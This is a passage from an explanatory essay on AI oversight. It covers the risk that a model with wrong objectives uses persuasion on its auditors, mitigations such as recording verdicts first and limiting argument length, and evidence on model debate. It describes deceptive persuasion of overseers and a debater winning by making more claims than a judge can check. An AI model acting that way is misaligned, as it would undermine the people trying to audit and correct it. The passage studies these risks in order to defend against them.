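Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion to influence the people auditing it. The results do not show that a model could talk an expert into accepting a false proof, because the participants were not experts, the questions were about policy, and a person can change their mind for good reasons. The models' advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. An evaluator can reduce the danger by having judges record a verdict before reading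 the system's argument, and by limiting the argument's length. A length limit does not remove the danger, since the restricted model was still as persuasive as a trained elite debater.

### Does debate between models help?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models debate each other, with a human as judge. If one model makes a misleading argument, the other has a reason to expose it. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that the judge could reach the right answer to a question too hard to settle alone.

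The best evidence for debate comes from cases where the debaters can see something that the judge cannot. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges did not have to rely only on the debaters' word. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

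When copies of one model debated to correct each other in experiments by Huang and colleagues, the results were less accurate than a simple vote among separate answers. Copies that share a misconception are unlikely to challenge it. Different models also share some errors, so they may often overlook the same flaw. Assigning one debater to attack an answer prompts it to search for a flaw, but it may still search in the wrong place.

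The persuasion experiments raise a further doubt about debate. If making many claims is persuasive in itself, a debater could win by making more than its opponent can answer or the judge can check. Equal limits on length would make this harder. Debate is therefore most promising when the debaters have different weaknesses and the judge can check the decisive claim directly, as with a quotation or a single step of a proof.
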